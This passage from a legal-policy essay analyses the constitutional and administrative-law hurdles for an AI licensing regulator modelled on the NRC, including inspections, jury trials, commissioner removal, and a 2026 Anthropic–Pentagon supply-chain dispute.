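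A rule against revealing how a company stores its weights restricts speech too. It should hold up against employees and contractors who agreed to it to get access, but it would be harder to enforce against journalists. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in recording it. A reporter who received a leaked list of failed security tests would have a similar defense. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act covers disclosure by any person, so an AI law that copied it word for word would be open to this challenge.

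### How much Congress can leave to the regulator

Congress can't give an agency unlimited power to make law, but the Supreme Court requires only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a test it kept in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Court last struck down a statute on this ground in 1935. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to protect public health and the common defense and security, which is vague but probably enough. In *Siegel*, the D.C. Circuit called the breadth of the agency's responsibility "virtually unique" and did not object to it.

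The greater danger now comes from how courts read broad statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance, a principle called the major questions doctrine. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used clause of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court stopped accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means.

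In 2023 the Fifth Circuit relied partly on the first of these doctrines to cancel an NRC license for a private storage site for spent fuel in Texas. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), but only because the challengers had not been parties to the licensing case. It did not finally settle whether the act allows such sites.

The NRC's reactor security rules are safer from legal challenge than an AI regulator's rules would be, because the AI regulator would have no similar legislative history to cite. Congress made the common defense and security a condition of every reactor license in 1954. It added specific security duties in 2005, when it knew how the NRC was using its powers.

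Suppose Congress let an AI licensing agency impose whatever rules were "necessary or desirable" for AI security, and the agency relied on those words to cap the size of new models. A developer who challenged the cap would have a good chance of winning by arguing that Congress meant to prevent theft and never agreed to limit AI progress.

The statute should therefore name the main powers it grants. It should say that the license covers training and possession, that data center operators need permits, and that the regulator can stop a training run over poor security. If Congress wants the regulator to be able to cap models, it should include that power too. The statute can leave smaller matters to the regulator, because under *Loper Bright* Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term such as "adequate protection". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave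 good reasons.

Judges also still defer to agencies on difficult technical facts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that courts should be at their most deferential when the NRC makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An AI regulator could expect similar deference only if it had experts and a written record to support its conclusions.

### Inspections without a warrant

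Inspectors normally need a warrant to enter a business without the owner's consent. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect little privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen vehicles. For the exception to apply, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to enforce the regulations, and the law must limit when, where and how far inspectors can search.

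The Court refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city had made it a crime for a hotel to refuse to show police its guest records on demand. The Court struck this down because a hotel could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. It noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels needed licenses too, but the Court saw nothing inherently dangerous about running a hotel.

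AI isn't among the four industries, and developers did business for years with almost no regulation. Developers could also argue that Congress shouldn't be able to remove a constitutional right by passing a licensing law. The regulator's best answer is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld surprise inspections of mines. The Court rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation qualify, and gave nuclear power as its example of a new industry too dangerous to exempt. The drug-testing cases about nuclear workers rest on similar reasoning.

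The regulator has the better argument that it can inspect, without a warrant, the rooms and computers that hold covered weights. Its case for searching every office and employee mailbox that way is much weaker. Congress could allow warrantless surprise inspections of the weights and require a warrant for everything else. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), inspectors can get such a warrant without evidence of a violation and without telling the company, so the requirement would hinder them little.

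A cloud provider's building permit should limit government agencies' hacking tests to named systems and forbid the agencies from using anything they learn about other customers.

### Fines and juries

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited agencies' power to impose fines themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that he had a right to a jury trial in federal court because the charge closely resembled an old common-law claim and the fine was meant to punish him.

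An AI regulator would rely on *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety Commission* (1977), in which the Court let an agency fine employers without a jury trial under new workplace safety rules that had no common-law equivalent. A rule that two people must approve every copy of a model also has no common-law equivalent. A developer would answer that careless storage of something dangerous is a kind of negligence, which juries have judged for centuries. The Court criticized *Atlas Roofing* in *Jarkesy* but didn't overrule it. The NRC's civil penalties could be challenged on the same grounds.

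Congress can avoid the risk from *Jarkesy* by making the regulator sue in federal court for any large fine. This would be slower, but fines don't stop a theft in progress anyway. *Jarkesy* was about money penalties, so it shouldn't prevent a regulator from ordering a company to disconnect a server or from suspending its permit. The law would also need a way to show jurors the evidence without making the company's security measures public.

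### Losing a license

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes someone's liberty or property. A company applying for its first license probably has no property right in it if the regulator has real discretion to refuse. A company that already has a license and has built a business on it does have a property right. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk small, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Companies that had already trained their models before the law passed would have the strongest claims.

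A developer also owns its weights. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A duty to guard the weights leaves them in the developer's possession, so the government should not have to pay compensation for imposing it. If the regulator moved the only usable copy to a government site, the developer could argue that the government had taken its property. The Atomic Energy Act provides for compensation when the NRC takes over a plant, and an AI law should provide for it when the regulator takes over a developer's weights.

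National security doesn't remove the right to fair procedures. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company should first have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it.

The Administrative Procedure Act already requires an agency to give a licensee written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or revoking its license, except in cases of willful violation or danger to the public. A company that applies for renewal on time also keeps its old license until the agency decides. A new applicant has no such protection against delay, so the AI statute should set a deadline for the first decision.

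An AI licensing law would also have to respect workers' rights. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an engineer at a defense contractor lost his clearance, and therefore his job, because of statements by people he could never question. The Supreme Court held that the Defense Department couldn't use this procedure without explicit authority from Congress or the president. If Congress wants to allow secret evidence in decisions about access to model weights, it should write the procedure into the statute, including the worker's appeal.

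A criminal ban must also tell people clearly what it forbids. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that compute thresholds are less clear than they look. For example, it may be unclear whether the total includes computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the company restarted. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer uses 8 × 10^25 on the final model and 3 × 10^25 on generating training data, the developer exceeds the threshold only if both count. The regulator could settle such questions by rule and issue advance rulings in doubtful cases, and Congress could reserve prison terms for willful violations.

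### Can the commissioners be independent?

Congress can no longer rely on fixed terms to protect a regulator from the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the president to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent for independent commissions. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's executive power must answer to the president.

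The ruling directly concerned one agency, but its reasoning also applies to the NRC, which writes binding rules and enforces them against private companies. It would apply equally well to an AI licensing commission. On the same day, the Court let a Federal Reserve governor keep her protection in a separate decision, which *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes as narrow. That exception depends on the central bank's unusual history, which an AI regulator would not share.

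If Congress protected AI commissioners from removal by the president, a court would probably strike down that clause and leave the agency's other powers intact. The licensing system could survive, but the president would control it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for a decision, or more than a bare majority of votes. These rules make it harder for one party to control a commission, but they can also stop the commission from acting.

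A licensing commission might have three members from the president's party and two from the other, and need four votes to suspend a license. The three members couldn't by themselves suspend a company they disliked. But if the president fired the other two, the commission couldn't suspend any company, even one with terrible security. A sensible compromise would require four votes for long suspensions and let a senior official issue short emergency orders.

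### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used security powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted the models available for "all lawful uses". On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models without the restrictions.

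Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations followed in March. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that it had to sue in two courts because the designations rested on two different statutes.

| | California case | Washington case |
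|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
| Scope | Government-wide ban, contractor boycott and designation | Exclusion from the department's supply chain |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, September 25, by 2–1 |

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government's main concern was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company showed that it had no access to a model once the department had installed it, and the government produced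 no contrary evidence.

The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin didn't believe this was the real reason, because the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the same usage limits were in force. Officials also kept negotiating after the designation and told the company that a deal was "very close".

The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in continued use of Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas held that Hegseth had exceeded no statutory or constitutional limit, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen Henderson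 dissented.

The department has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. But that uncertainty is mainly a reason to buy from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer argued at the D.C. Circuit hearing (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). It doesn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the military, and the government conceded in California that no statute allowed that order.

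Neither case was settled by late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

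### Protecting licensees from retaliation

The Pentagon was a customer, so Anthropic could keep selling to the public, whereas a licensing regulator could close the whole business. Courts would give the regulator less leeway on free speech than they give a government choosing its suppliers, but a company might run out of money before it won. The split between the two courts also makes it unwise to rely on judges alone to spot a pretext.

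The statute should list the grounds for refusing or suspending a license, all of them about security. It should bar the regulator from considering a company's public statements, its politics or the uses it prohibits. Judge Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken the same action without Anthropic's criticism, and Congress could write that burden of proof into the law.

The government should notify a developer before penalizing it, unless weights are in immediate danger. Lin relied on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, which the government had labeled a Chinese military company. Without a specific reason for urgency, the government must first show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Notice would have helped the Pentagon too, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access before anyone acted on it.

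The statute should bar the regulator from telling customers to stop dealing with a company. Courts should begin reviewing an emergency order within days, in private if the evidence is secret. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances. A developer that had to stop all training for six months could lose its place in the industry, so Congress should tell courts to weigh that loss when they decide whether to pause an order.
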